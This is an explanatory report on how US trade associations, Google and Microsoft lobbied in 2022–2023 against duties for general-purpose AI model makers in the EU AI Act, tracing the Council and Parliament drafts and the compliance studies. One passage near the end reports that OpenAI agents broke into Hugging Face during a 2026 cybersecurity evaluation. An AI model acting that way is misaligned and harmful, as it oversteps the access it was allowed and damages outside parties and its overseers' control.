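# US industry opposition to the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI, 2022–2023

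## What rules for general-purpose AI were proposed, and which US associations opposed them?

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, on 21 April 2021. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents member states' governments), then amended it and negotiated over it until December 2023. One of their disputes concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can serve many different tasks. The language model behind ChatGPT is an example. The Commission's proposal gave the makers of such models no duties of their own, but the Council and Parliament both drafted some in 2022 and 2023. Four trade associations that represent American companies in Brussels (AmCham EU, CCIA Europe, BSA and ITI) opposed these duties, as did firms such as Google and Microsoft. They argued that duties should fall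 on whoever puts a model to a risky use.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission sorted uses of AI into tiers of risk, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, illustrates with examples. The proposal would ban the uses in the top tier, such as social scoring by governments. The next tier, high-risk uses, included scoring exams, assisting in surgery and weighing the reliability of evidence for the police. A third tier faced lighter rules, including a requirement that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The proposal placed no duties on spam filters, video games and most other applications.

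Whether a system fell in the high-risk tier depended mostly on its intended purpose. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same software could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on what its provider offered it for.

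The Commission's 2021 text assigned most duties to the provider, the party that develops a system and places it on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system had to meet requirements on data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, assess whether the system met them, register it in an EU database and report serious incidents. The deployer, which the text called the "user", had fewer duties. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, users had to follow the provider's instructions, use relevant data where they controlled the input, monitor the system, suspend it if it seemed to present a risk, and keep its logs.

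This arrangement suits a product that one firm designs for one job, but it suits a general-purpose model badly. If a small company built a tool for screening job applicants on another firm's language model, the small company, as the downstream provider, would have to answer for the quality of training data it had never seen, because hiring is a high-risk use. The firm that trained the model would know far more about the data, but it never offered the model for hiring, and the proposal put no binding duty on it. AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022) noted that the Commission's text did not mention general-purpose AI. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) attribute the difficulty to the design itself, because a system without a specific purpose gives no basis for assigning it to a risk category.

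### The Council's drafts, 2021–2022

The member state holding the Council's six-month rotating Presidency writes its compromise texts. Slovenia held it in late 2021 and was the first to address the gap, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November. Under its new Article 52a, placing a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself subject the maker to any requirements. Anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with one, would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties, whether or not they had modified it. The article also covered use, so an employer that used a general-purpose model to rank job applicants could legally have become a provider. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*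 (2021), gave as the reason that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose.

France took over in January 2022 and reversed this. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a Presidency text of 13 May, replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. The new articles applied to any general-purpose system that *may* be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Logging and human oversight, which depend more on the setting in which the system is used, were left out. The provider would also have to carry out its own conformity assessment, monitor the system after sale, keep the documentation for ten years and give downstream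 providers the information they needed to comply.

Most of the French text's legal effect came from one line in Article 4b. Under that line, any reference to a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules meant its *possible* high-risk use. This was close to the opposite of the Commission's test, because a general-purpose model has many possible uses and its provider chooses few of them.

Micro, small and medium-sized enterprises were exempt from the duties in Article 4b, so these would have fallen on larger companies. Under Article 4c, a provider was also exempt if its instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses.

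The Czech Presidency, which began in July 2022, kept the French structure but left the details of the requirements for later. The Council of the EU (2022) reworked Article 4b(1) in its third compromise text that September to tailor the requirements to general-purpose systems. In the final version, the full set of high-risk requirements, a longer list than the French one, would apply to these systems only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act (secondary legislation that fills in the detail of a law). The Commission would have 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to adopt it, after a consultation and an impact assessment, and could adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible. Nobody could therefore tell in 2022 how heavy the duties would be. The Council explained that using an implementing act would leave member states the final say.

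The member states' ambassadors approved this text unanimously on 18 November. Ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's negotiating position, or "general approach" (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022*, 2022).

The exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses remained, with conditions. Providers had to exclude all high-risk uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reasons to consider that the system might be misused. A provider that learned of misuse had to take "necessary and proportionate" measures against it. The breadth of this exemption, in Article 4c, is hard to judge. On a generous reading, a company could avoid the whole regime by adding a sentence to its terms of service, but a strict reading made the exemption almost useless to the maker of a popular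 chatbot, who can hardly claim to have no reason to expect misuse.

### Parliament's position and Article 28b

Parliament moved more slowly. Its Legal Affairs Committee, with the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss as rapporteur, issued its *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) on 12 September 2022. According to AmCham EU, Article 23a of the opinion introduced compliance duties for GPAI providers. But the opinion was only advice to the two committees in charge, whose rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

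OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. In early 2023 the two rapporteurs suggested keeping the tier system and adding systems that generate complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list. This would have covered a chatbot whether people used it to draft emails or propaganda. Parliament instead wrote a separate article for the models underlying such systems.

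It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the entry for the vote in its legislative record. The new category was the "foundation model". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) gives the definition: a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Under Article 28b, as EUR-Lex prints it, the provider of such a model had to do the following before putting it on the market:

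1. Identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and throughout development, and document the risks that remained. The article suggested involving independent experts.
2. Use only datasets under appropriate data governance, which included checking the suitability of sources and looking for bias.
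3. Design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (openness to correction), safety and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, and test for them.
4. Apply standards for cutting energy use, resource use and waste, once those standards existed, and build in the means to measure and log consumption.
5. Write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that downstream providers could meet their own obligations.
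6. Set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance.
7. Register the model in the EU database.

The provider also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Three more duties applied where the model served generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They bound the model's provider and also any firm that specialised a foundation model into a generative system:

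1. Make sure people know that they are interacting with an AI system.
2. Train the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, without prejudice to freedom of expression.
3. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Any company that made a foundation model owed these duties, even if the model had no actual or possible high-risk use. They applied whether the company provided the model on its own, inside a product, as a service or under an open-source licence. Article 28b had no counterpart to Article 4c, so a provider could not avoid the duties by disclaiming high-risk uses. This was the sharpest break with the 2021 design in any of the drafts, and it explains why the associations treated Parliament's text as a bigger problem than the Council's.

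Parliament's text gave model makers new duties without relieving deployers of theirs. According to *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, users of foundation models fell outside Article 28b but could still owe duties under the high-risk rules. Parliament also made those rules stricter. Deployers of most high-risk systems would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and those with control over a system would have to assign trained people to oversee it. Another new article protected small firms from unfair terms imposed by a larger supplier, such as a clause passing the supplier's penalties on to them.

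Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated over the two positions in closed talks known as the trilogue. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish Presidency dated 28 November, proposed combining them. Every provider of a "general-purpose AI model" would have to evaluate and document it, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, summarise its training content and make synthetic output detectable. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would have further duties, including risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, and significant market reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Providers could show compliance by following codes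 of practice.

### The four associations

The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) speaks on trade, investment and competitiveness for American companies of all kinds that do business in Europe. It is separate from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in Washington and from AmCham Ireland. It published its first paper on the Act in July 2021, three months after the Act was proposed. Google and Microsoft were members.

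The other three represent only the technology industry. CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. BSA, also called The Software Alliance, mainly represents companies that sell software to other businesses, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce. ITI, the Information Technology Industry Council, has the broadest membership of the three, from hardware makers to internet platforms. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

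The associations' memberships overlapped considerably. Google belonged to AmCham EU, CCIA Europe and ITI, and Microsoft to AmCham EU, BSA and ITI. Both companies also lobbied in their own names. Four position papers making the same demand are therefore weaker evidence of broad business opinion than they seem. Many members of BSA and AmCham EU also did not build large models. They would be downstream providers or deployers, who would have to meet the obligations if the law did not place them on model makers.

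### Timeline of the drafts

| Date | Text | Who would owe what |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal | Providers of high-risk systems owe most duties; no mention of GPAI |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian Presidency, Article 52a | GPAI makers owe nothing; whoever gives the system a regulated purpose becomes its provider |
| 13 May 2022 | French Presidency, Articles 4a–4c | GPAI providers owe selected high-risk requirements if a high-risk use is possible |
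| 12 September 2022 | Legal Affairs Committee opinion, Article 23a | GPAI providers owe compliance duties |
| September 2022 | Czech Presidency, third text | Requirements for GPAI providers to be tailored to their systems |
| 6 December 2022 | Council general approach | GPAI providers owe high-risk requirements as a later Commission act adapts them, unless they exclude all high-risk uses |
| Early 2023 | Rapporteurs' idea | Providers of some text generators owe the full high-risk duties |
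| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position, Article 28b | All foundation model providers owe duties, with more for generative AI |
| 28 November 2023 | Spanish Presidency's compromise | All GPAI model providers owe limited duties, with more for systemic risk |

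## Why did the associations want duties to fall on deployers, and does the argument hold?

The argument against duties for model makers is older than any draft that contained them. On 6 August 2021, nearly four months before the Slovenian text, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in Washington sent the Commission its views on the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments concerning the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) include a request that the Act make one thing explicit: a user who develops a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system must meet the high-risk requirements. American companies and associations repeated this through 2022, once France had proposed duties for GPAI providers. Their case had four steps:

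1. Risk comes from the use of a model.
2. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use.
3. The deployer knows the use and can comply with the rules for it.
4. The deployer should therefore bear the duties.

"Deployer" is ambiguous here because industry papers often used it for downstream providers as well. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), for instance, defines deployers as those who put a system to a high-risk use or supply the finished system to consumers. Both groups work with a model that someone else made.

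### The documents of 2022

In April 2022, before the French text appeared, Google vice president Marian Croak told a Politico conference sponsored by Google that the law needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of users, deployers and providers. On 11 July, Google sent the Commission a paper arguing that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their makers would find the rules on data governance and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". The quotations come from *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), written for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Schyns used a copy of Google's paper released under freedom of information rules.

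On 27 September, ten associations led by BSA issued a joint statement urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI (BSA, 2022). According to Tech Monitor, they objected that the drafts would bring AI that was not high-risk into the Act's scope, contradict the Commission's assessment of the legislative options, severely affect open-source development, and hold back innovation and the uptake of AI in Europe. In an accompanying paper, the associations gave the example of a tool that extracts information from documents ranging from university transcripts to government forms, and that customers then adapt. They argued that its developer would have to assess in advance the risks of every sector where a customer might use it, and keep monitoring the tool in operation. Because the documents contain personal data, this monitoring could conflict with data protection law.

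The example fits the French text better than the Czech text then under discussion. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) records that the Czech text no longer applied the requirements directly.

It is unclear whether AmCham EU signed the statement. Besides BSA, the only signatory Schyns names is Allied for Startups, a network whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Neither BSA's announcement nor Tech Monitor's report mentions AmCham EU, and Tech Monitor calls the ten signatories "software industry associations", which would be an odd description of a general chamber of commerce.

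AmCham EU took the same position in its own paper that November. It argued that general-purpose tools and programming interfaces are not AI systems until someone defines a use for them, so a provider's duties should fall on whoever determines the intended purpose. It asked Parliament and the Council to return to the Commission's original text. AmCham EU called most of the high-risk requirements "on the whole sensible", if sometimes too prescriptive, so its dispute with the drafts was mainly about who should meet them.

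That autumn, the US government warned in a non-paper, an unofficial statement of its views, that risk-management duties for GPAI providers could be very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) dates the document to October, while Schyns dates it to September. According to Euractiv, much of the wording came from feedback the US government had sent to EU lawmakers in March.

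Microsoft's role is less clear. Schyns attributes to the company an open letter to the Czech Presidency containing the claim that nobody can comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. Nearly identical sentences appear in the 7 November letter that the Czech confederation sent to three Czech ministers on behalf of its AI platform and a group of companies and academic institutions. Schyns was probably quoting this letter. If so, the claim came from a coalition of which Microsoft was at most one member.

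### Whether risk comes from use

Much of the argument for placing duties on deployers holds, because the risk of a general-purpose model depends on how it is used. A language model that makes things up is harmless when it writes a poem but dangerous when it summarises a patient's allergies. Politico (2022) quoted the ten associations as saying that general-purpose AI has "a multitude of often low-risk use cases", which was a fair point.

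But some flaws are present before anyone chooses a use for a model. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) lists several: models produce hate speech, absorb narrow or biased views from their training data, and memorise and repeat phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. The AI Now Institute and other groups released the brief in April 2023 as a direct answer to the case for putting duties on deployers. It argues that these harms carry over into whatever customers build on the model, and that only changes to the model itself can address them.

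A downstream firm can filter phone numbers out of a model's answers, or test for slurs and block them, so it goes too far to say that only the developer can address such flaws. But every firm that rents the model has to build its own filter, and the filter doesn't remove the flaw, which comes largely from training. How the model is used determines how much damage the flaw does. If the law regulates only the use, the firm responsible for the damage may have no access to the training that produced the flaw.

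AmCham EU replied that duties for every GPAI provider would add cost and complexity without addressing actual risks, because most uses are harmless. This is a good argument against putting every general-purpose model through the full high-risk procedure, but a much weaker one against a narrow duty, such as testing whether a model repeats private data, since that flaw matters in almost any product with outside users.

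### Whether makers can foresee uses

The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic pressed this point the most. It wrote that predicting all the risks of a system with one purpose is already hard, and that a general-purpose tool may have hundreds or thousands of applications. The other side largely agreed. Gebru and colleagues concede that no single body may be able to imagine every use of a model.

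Adam Leon Smith of the company Dragonfly, who represented UK industry in the EU's AI standards group, told Tech Monitor that a component is arguably riskier when someone uses it in a way its developers did not envisage. On this view, contrary to the associations' argument, developers' ignorance of future uses is a reason to regulate the component. That may be right, but it gives developers little idea of what to test for.

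Catelijne Muller, president of the AI policy organisation ALLAI, proposed a narrower duty in a written statement to the German Bundestag, under which the maker would answer only for reasonably foreseeable uses. The Act lists its high-risk uses, so a company can check which of them its model could serve instead of guessing at thousands of products. For example, any maker of a language model knows that its model can read CVs.

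The maker cannot know details such as which country the applicants come from, what jobs they want, and whether the recruiter studies the model's ranking or simply follows it. The associations were right that downstream companies hold this knowledge, and right to worry about the French wording, under which any *possible* high-risk use counted. Their point supports limiting the maker's duties, but it supports an exemption only if the Czech letter's larger claim is also true, that a maker that does not know the purpose cannot meet any of the requirements.

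### A CV-screening tool on a rented model

Suppose a firm of ten people builds a tool to rank job applicants. It pays for access to a large language model that runs on the model maker's servers. The firm writes the prompts and scoring criteria, then sells the finished tool to employers. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the tool must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Under AmCham EU's proposal, the firm would have all the provider's duties because it chose the intended purpose.

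Elsewhere in the same paper, AmCham EU proposed a different test, that each obligation should go to the actor able to fulfil it at the point in the system's life when it applies. It was writing about the providers and users of high-risk systems, but the principle works just as well one step further up the supply chain. The table applies the test to the articles as the Commission drafted them in 2021.

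| Article | Duty | What the small firm or the employer can do | What only the model's maker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Assess the risks of ranking applicants and test the tool | Reduce flaws in the model itself |
| 10 | Govern training, validation and test data, and look for bias | Choose suitable CVs for testing and check any data it adds | Examine the data that trained the model |
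| 11 | Write technical documentation | Describe the tool, its prompts and its tests | Describe the model's design and training |
| 12 | Log the system's operation | Log the CVs, the scores and the model version | Almost nothing |
| 13 | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions | Write instructions for recruiters | Disclose what it knows of the model's limits |
| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Build in a review step; train recruiters to overrule the ranking | Almost nothing |
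| 15 | Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure the ranking's accuracy and secure the tool | Harden the model, for example against poisoned training data |

The last column resembles a complaint from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of 45,000 small technology firms. Its *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* says that such firms would have no access to the source data covered by Article 10. They also could not write the full documentation for Article 11, build in the accuracy and robustness required by Article 15, or guarantee that the model's maker had managed its risks properly under Article 9. By then, the Commission had reached a similar view. Manelli's *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs* reports that Commission official Irina Orssich told a webinar on the French text that users might be unable to comply, whereas providers had been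 present since the initial design and were better equipped.

The alliance understates what a small firm can do. If the tool marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, the firm can discover this without seeing any training data, by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and comparing the scores. It can then remove the names, although the model may infer the same information from schools or languages. It can also switch to a better model if another supplier has one. But it cannot trace the bias to its source or retrain the model, and its tests may no longer hold if the maker updates the model.

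Article 10 of the 2021 text required training data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, in light of the system's intended purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called this technically infeasible because no dataset is complete or free of errors. A model trained on a large part of the web presents a further difficulty, because nobody can judge whether the data are relevant without knowing the intended purpose. The maker doesn't know that purpose, and the small firm that does know it doesn't have the data. Google's warning that its data governance duties might prove impossible to meet is therefore believable, at least for this article as the Commission wrote it.

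The Czech letter's claim about *any* of the requirements is not believable. A maker can record how it trained a model, protect the model against attack and disclose its known weaknesses without knowing that somebody will screen CVs with it, because these tasks depend little on the model's purpose.

By AmCham EU's own test, the maker should document the training, examine the training data (as far as possible without a set purpose for the model) and make sure the model is robust. Logging and human oversight should stay with the small firm and the employer, while risk management and instructions need work from both sides. This division is very close to the French text of May 2022, which left out logging and human oversight and kept the other duties. AmCham EU's principle that duties follow the intended purpose and its principle that duties follow ability lead to different results when one company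 trains the model and another decides what it is for.

### Contracts instead of duties

The associations answered that a downstream firm that lacks information can ask for it, and can make the maker's help a condition of the contract. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic compared this to manufacturing, where the company that sells the final product holds its suppliers to commitments. It added that GPAI providers have a commercial interest in helping their customers comply, so the law might encourage cooperation but should not require it. AmCham EU and the technology association DigitalEurope, which Schyns quotes, also wanted companies to be able to divide obligations by contract.

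Negotiating by contract may well work for a large customer. A bank that spends millions on a model can insist on documentation, and the maker has good reason to supply it, but a ten-person firm accepts standard terms. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance noted that only a handful of companies supply such models and that small firms would depend entirely on their good faith. Even a large customer cannot obtain a record of where the training data came from if the maker never kept one. Someone has to keep that record during training, before most of the customers exist.

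The American non-paper made the contract argument harder to defend. According to Euractiv, the US government also opposed requiring GPAI providers to cooperate with their users and disclose confidential information to them, even with safeguards. If the EU had followed this advice in full, the CV-screening firm would have had to meet the high-risk duties without any legal right to the information it needed to do so. An information duty is probably the least burdensome remedy for the gaps in the table, and it is hard to see how a government could oppose it on the ground that risk comes from how a system is used.

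The Czech confederation's own proposal was more accommodating. It suggested a provision modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, that would entitle deployers to a written agreement setting out the developer's obligations. Deployers could demand this only if the developer had agreed to supply its system for a high-risk use.

The confederation's proposal is closer to the Council's general approach than the tone of the letter suggests. The Council's text gave a maker duties unless it ruled out high-risk uses in good faith, while the confederation's did so only if the maker had accepted such a use. Under both, a maker could avoid the duties by refusing high-risk uses such as hiring. But if the maker said nothing, which is likely to be common, it would have duties under the Council's text and none under the confederation's.

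Critics of the industry disliked even the Council's version. Gebru and colleagues called the disclaimer a dangerous loophole that would let large developers pass all liability to firms without the resources or access to examine a model. Leon Smith, who also wanted general-purpose AI in the law, told Tech Monitor that the same exemption made the burden light, since a developer only had to add a line or two to its instructions. These two arguments for regulation are hard to reconcile. If a line in the instructions is enough, the burden is light because the law requires little of the maker, and the CV-screening firm is left with a model that the maker has told it not to use for screening CVs.

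On cost, the alliance argues that a few makers can check their models once, more cheaply than hundreds of customers can each try to check the same model from outside. Schyns quotes BSA's reply that developers large and small would face requirements that were sometimes technically insurmountable, and that users would lose access to their tools. Allied for Startups added that many European start-ups also made general-purpose systems. However, the French text had exempted small and medium-sized companies from most of the duties, which greatly weakens this argument.

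The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's argument about costs to small firms is hard to reconcile with its position on deployers. In its comments, the Chamber cited a Commission-sponsored study and said that a quality management system could cost up to €400,000, which few start-ups or small businesses could pay. Yet under the proposal in the same comments, a start-up would have had to comply with the high-risk rules whenever it adapted a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use.

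Both sides had an interest in where the duties fell, because the alliance's members rent models and BSA's members include companies that sell them. Sebastiano Toffaletti, the alliance's secretary general, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some small firms in the alliance's network to sign the BSA letter, and that the alliance had advised against it because it saw no benefit for them.

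Moving duties to the model's maker would not have solved the small firms' problem either. After the Act had given model makers duties of their own, Toffaletti wrote in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that small companies were struggling to prepare for the high-risk rules. He blamed the EU for failing to provide the tools companies needed to comply, and asked for a delay.

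## How did they respond to Parliament's foundation model article?

Article 28b put duties on the maker of every foundation model, regardless of how the model was used. The associations had argued against such duties throughout 2022, and after Parliament's vote in June 2023 they could change the text only in the trilogue. CCIA Europe set out its demands a month later in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023).

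### CCIA Europe's demands

CCIA Europe opposed any separate layer of duties for foundation models. It thought the Council's text was closer to the Commission's original design because it took high-risk uses into account, but still found it too broad. It pointed out that models that recognise straight lines and other basic shapes count as general-purpose AI and have many harmless uses in industry and education. It proposed that providers should have a list of adapted duties only if someone deployed their model in a high-risk area, and that they should not have to carry out a conformity assessment.

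It also proposed keeping the Council's exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses and extending it to foundation models. Providers that used a model only in their own services would be exempt too. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply would be exempt until someone substantially modified them, which would have covered GPT-4 and its 2023 competitors.

The exemption for companies that rule out high-risk uses fits Article 28b badly. It made some sense in the Council's text, where the duties existed because of possible high-risk uses. But Parliament's duties also covered energy use and copyright, and forbidding customers to screen CVs with a model does not reduce the electricity or the number of books used to train it. In *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models*, the Mozilla Foundation called the exemption a loophole, as Gebru and colleagues had before it.

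CCIA Europe endorsed Article 28(2) of Parliament's text, which required the provider of a general-purpose system to give downstream firms technical documentation, other relevant information and technical help. On this point it accepted more than the Czech confederation and the US government had in 2022, though it still wanted companies to settle the details by contract where necessary.

It also wanted to move two of the generative AI duties to deployers, namely telling people that they are dealing with a machine and guarding against illegal output. It gave the example of ChatGPT, where it thought the duties would work best if they applied to the chatbot and not the underlying GPT-3 model. This is plainly right for the notice, since the chatbot has the screen to show it on. It is only half right for illegal output, because a chatbot's operator can filter answers, but Article 28b would have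 required safeguards in the training and design of the model. The example also obscures this difficulty, because OpenAI made both the chatbot and the model and would have owed the duty either way.

AmCham EU published its priorities for the trilogue on 16 July. In the summary, it asked for a tight definition of "high-risk", no overlap with other laws and uniform enforcement across the EU, but did not mention foundation models. It took a public position on foundation models in September, when it signed a joint letter that CCIA Europe organised.

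### Did Article 28b go "far beyond" the high-risk rules?

CCIA Europe claimed that Article 28b went "far beyond" what providers of high-risk systems had to do. Its example was the duty to identify and reduce risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, in addition to health, safety and fundamental rights. This was a poor example because Parliament's amended high-risk rules named the same risks in Article 9. The table compares the two sets of duties as Parliament adopted them.

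| Duty in Parliament's text | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, govern data, write documentation, run a quality management system, register | Yes | Yes |
| Consider risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Yes | Yes |
| Make it possible to log energy use | Yes | Yes, and reduce it once standards exist |
| Carry out a conformity assessment | Yes | No |
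| Provide for human oversight and logs of the system's operation | Yes | No |
| Monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Build in safeguards against illegal output | No | Only for generative AI |
| Summarise copyrighted training material | No | Only for generative AI |
| Comply even without a high-risk use | No | Yes |

Most of the high-risk duties that Article 28b left out are expensive. Sidley told its clients that the Act's most onerous obligations did not apply to a model merely because it was a foundation model. CCIA Europe knew this, since it asked negotiators in the same paper to drop the Council's conformity assessment "in line with the Parliament text".

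It also objected to an "obligation to involve independent experts", which it called disproportionate and unworkable. Article 28b mentioned such experts only as an example of an appropriate method, so CCIA Europe was describing the draft as stricter than it was. The worry had some basis, though, because a regulator might have come to expect independent experts in practice.

Article 28b did go much further in scope, since it also covered models without a high-risk use. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, supports the industry on this point. Bruegel considered the duties a positive step but thought they lacked detail. It saw no need to apply all of them in full to all providers, whatever their size, and warned that doing so might strengthen the firms already ahead, including OpenAI, Anthropic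 and Google DeepMind.

### Could providers comply?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said during a tour of European capitals in 2023 that the company would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He later withdrew the threat. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models tested how far providers were from complying and published the results the day after Parliament's vote.

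In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers from Parliament's text. They kept the 12 they could judge from public information and wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each, for a maximum score of 48. The two lead authors then separately graded ten providers, each on its flagship model. Their grades agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the whole team settled the differences.

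No provider came close to full marks. Tech Brew (2023) gives the scores of the best-known models:

- BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, got 36.
- Google's PaLM 2 got 27.
- OpenAI's GPT-4 got 25.
- Meta's LLaMA got 21.

AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below a quarter of the maximum. Providers did worst on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. The draft required providers to explain which risks they had failed to mitigate and why, but none of the ten did.

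Low scores in June 2023 show only that companies were not yet meeting requirements that no law imposed on them. To judge whether companies could comply, Bommasani and colleagues added up the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement. The total was 42, almost 90% of the maximum. They concluded that the 12 requirements were achievable, and that many providers could score in the high 30s or the 40s by making plausible changes.

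The composite score is less reassuring than it looks because it combines two kinds of company. Developers that release their models openly tend to disclose their data and computing power. The open-source group EleutherAI, for example, got 19 of 20 points for these. But these developers have little control over what happens to a model after release. Google, which kept PaLM 2 on its own servers, got 11 of 12 points for deployment. To do well on both, a company would have to publish what its competitors keep secret and also control access to its model. This is technically possible, but it may be a real sacrifice for a commercial developer. OpenAI had cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4's training.

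Bommasani and colleagues also note that the 10 requirements they left out include a few of the most substantive ones, so their scores understate the difficulty of complying with the whole article. The study is good evidence that companies could have met the disclosure duties, but much weaker evidence on whether a company could have shown a regulator that it had reduced a model's risks to democracy. Stanford CRFM engaged extensively with EU legislators in the months that followed, according to its *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

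CCIA Europe objected most sharply to the duty to summarize copyrighted training data. It argued that many models train on the entire open web, so a summary would amount to disclosing everything on the internet. The problem is real, since most text online is under copyright and nobody keeps a register of it. But Parliament asked for a sufficiently detailed summary, which a company could have written by naming its main datasets and sources. CCIA Europe also argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which implies that the companies had more specific information about their training data to disclose.

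Its better argument was that EU law already covered the matter, because the Copyright Directive lets rights holders forbid the use of their works for data mining. The argument is weak on enforcement, because a publisher that has opted out cannot easily find out whether a developer complied unless the developer discloses what it used.

### Models that a company keeps to itself

CCIA Europe justified the exemption for in-house models by saying that a provider remains in full control of a system that third parties cannot use, so "potential risks remain very low". Microsoft similarly asked to exempt foundation models that a company does not place on the market.

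CCIA Europe wanted to exempt models that a provider used only "for their own services". Calling such models "in-house" is misleading, because a search engine or a chatbot with millions of users is also one of a provider's own services. Under this wording, Google could have built a model into its search engine without having any obligations under Article 28b, as long as it did not let other firms build on the model.

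Even a model with no outside users can cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 agents took part, and the main model behind them was internal, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The models of 2023 could not have done this, so CCIA Europe may have been right about the risks at the time. But it proposed a permanent exemption, on the ground that a company fully controls whatever it does not share.

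### Google, Microsoft and the US government

Google and Microsoft also sent their own papers to member states during the trilogue. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of them from the Swedish government under freedom of information rules and describes them in *Byte by byte*.

Microsoft and Google both wanted to remove the copyright disclosure, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Both also wanted to narrow the duty to label AI output. Microsoft would have limited it to images, audio and video, and Google to deepfakes, so text from a chatbot would have needed no label under either proposal. Microsoft wanted the environmental duty to cover only energy efficiency. Meta sent member states a 134-page table that imitated the negotiators' working document, with a column for "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text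 would go.

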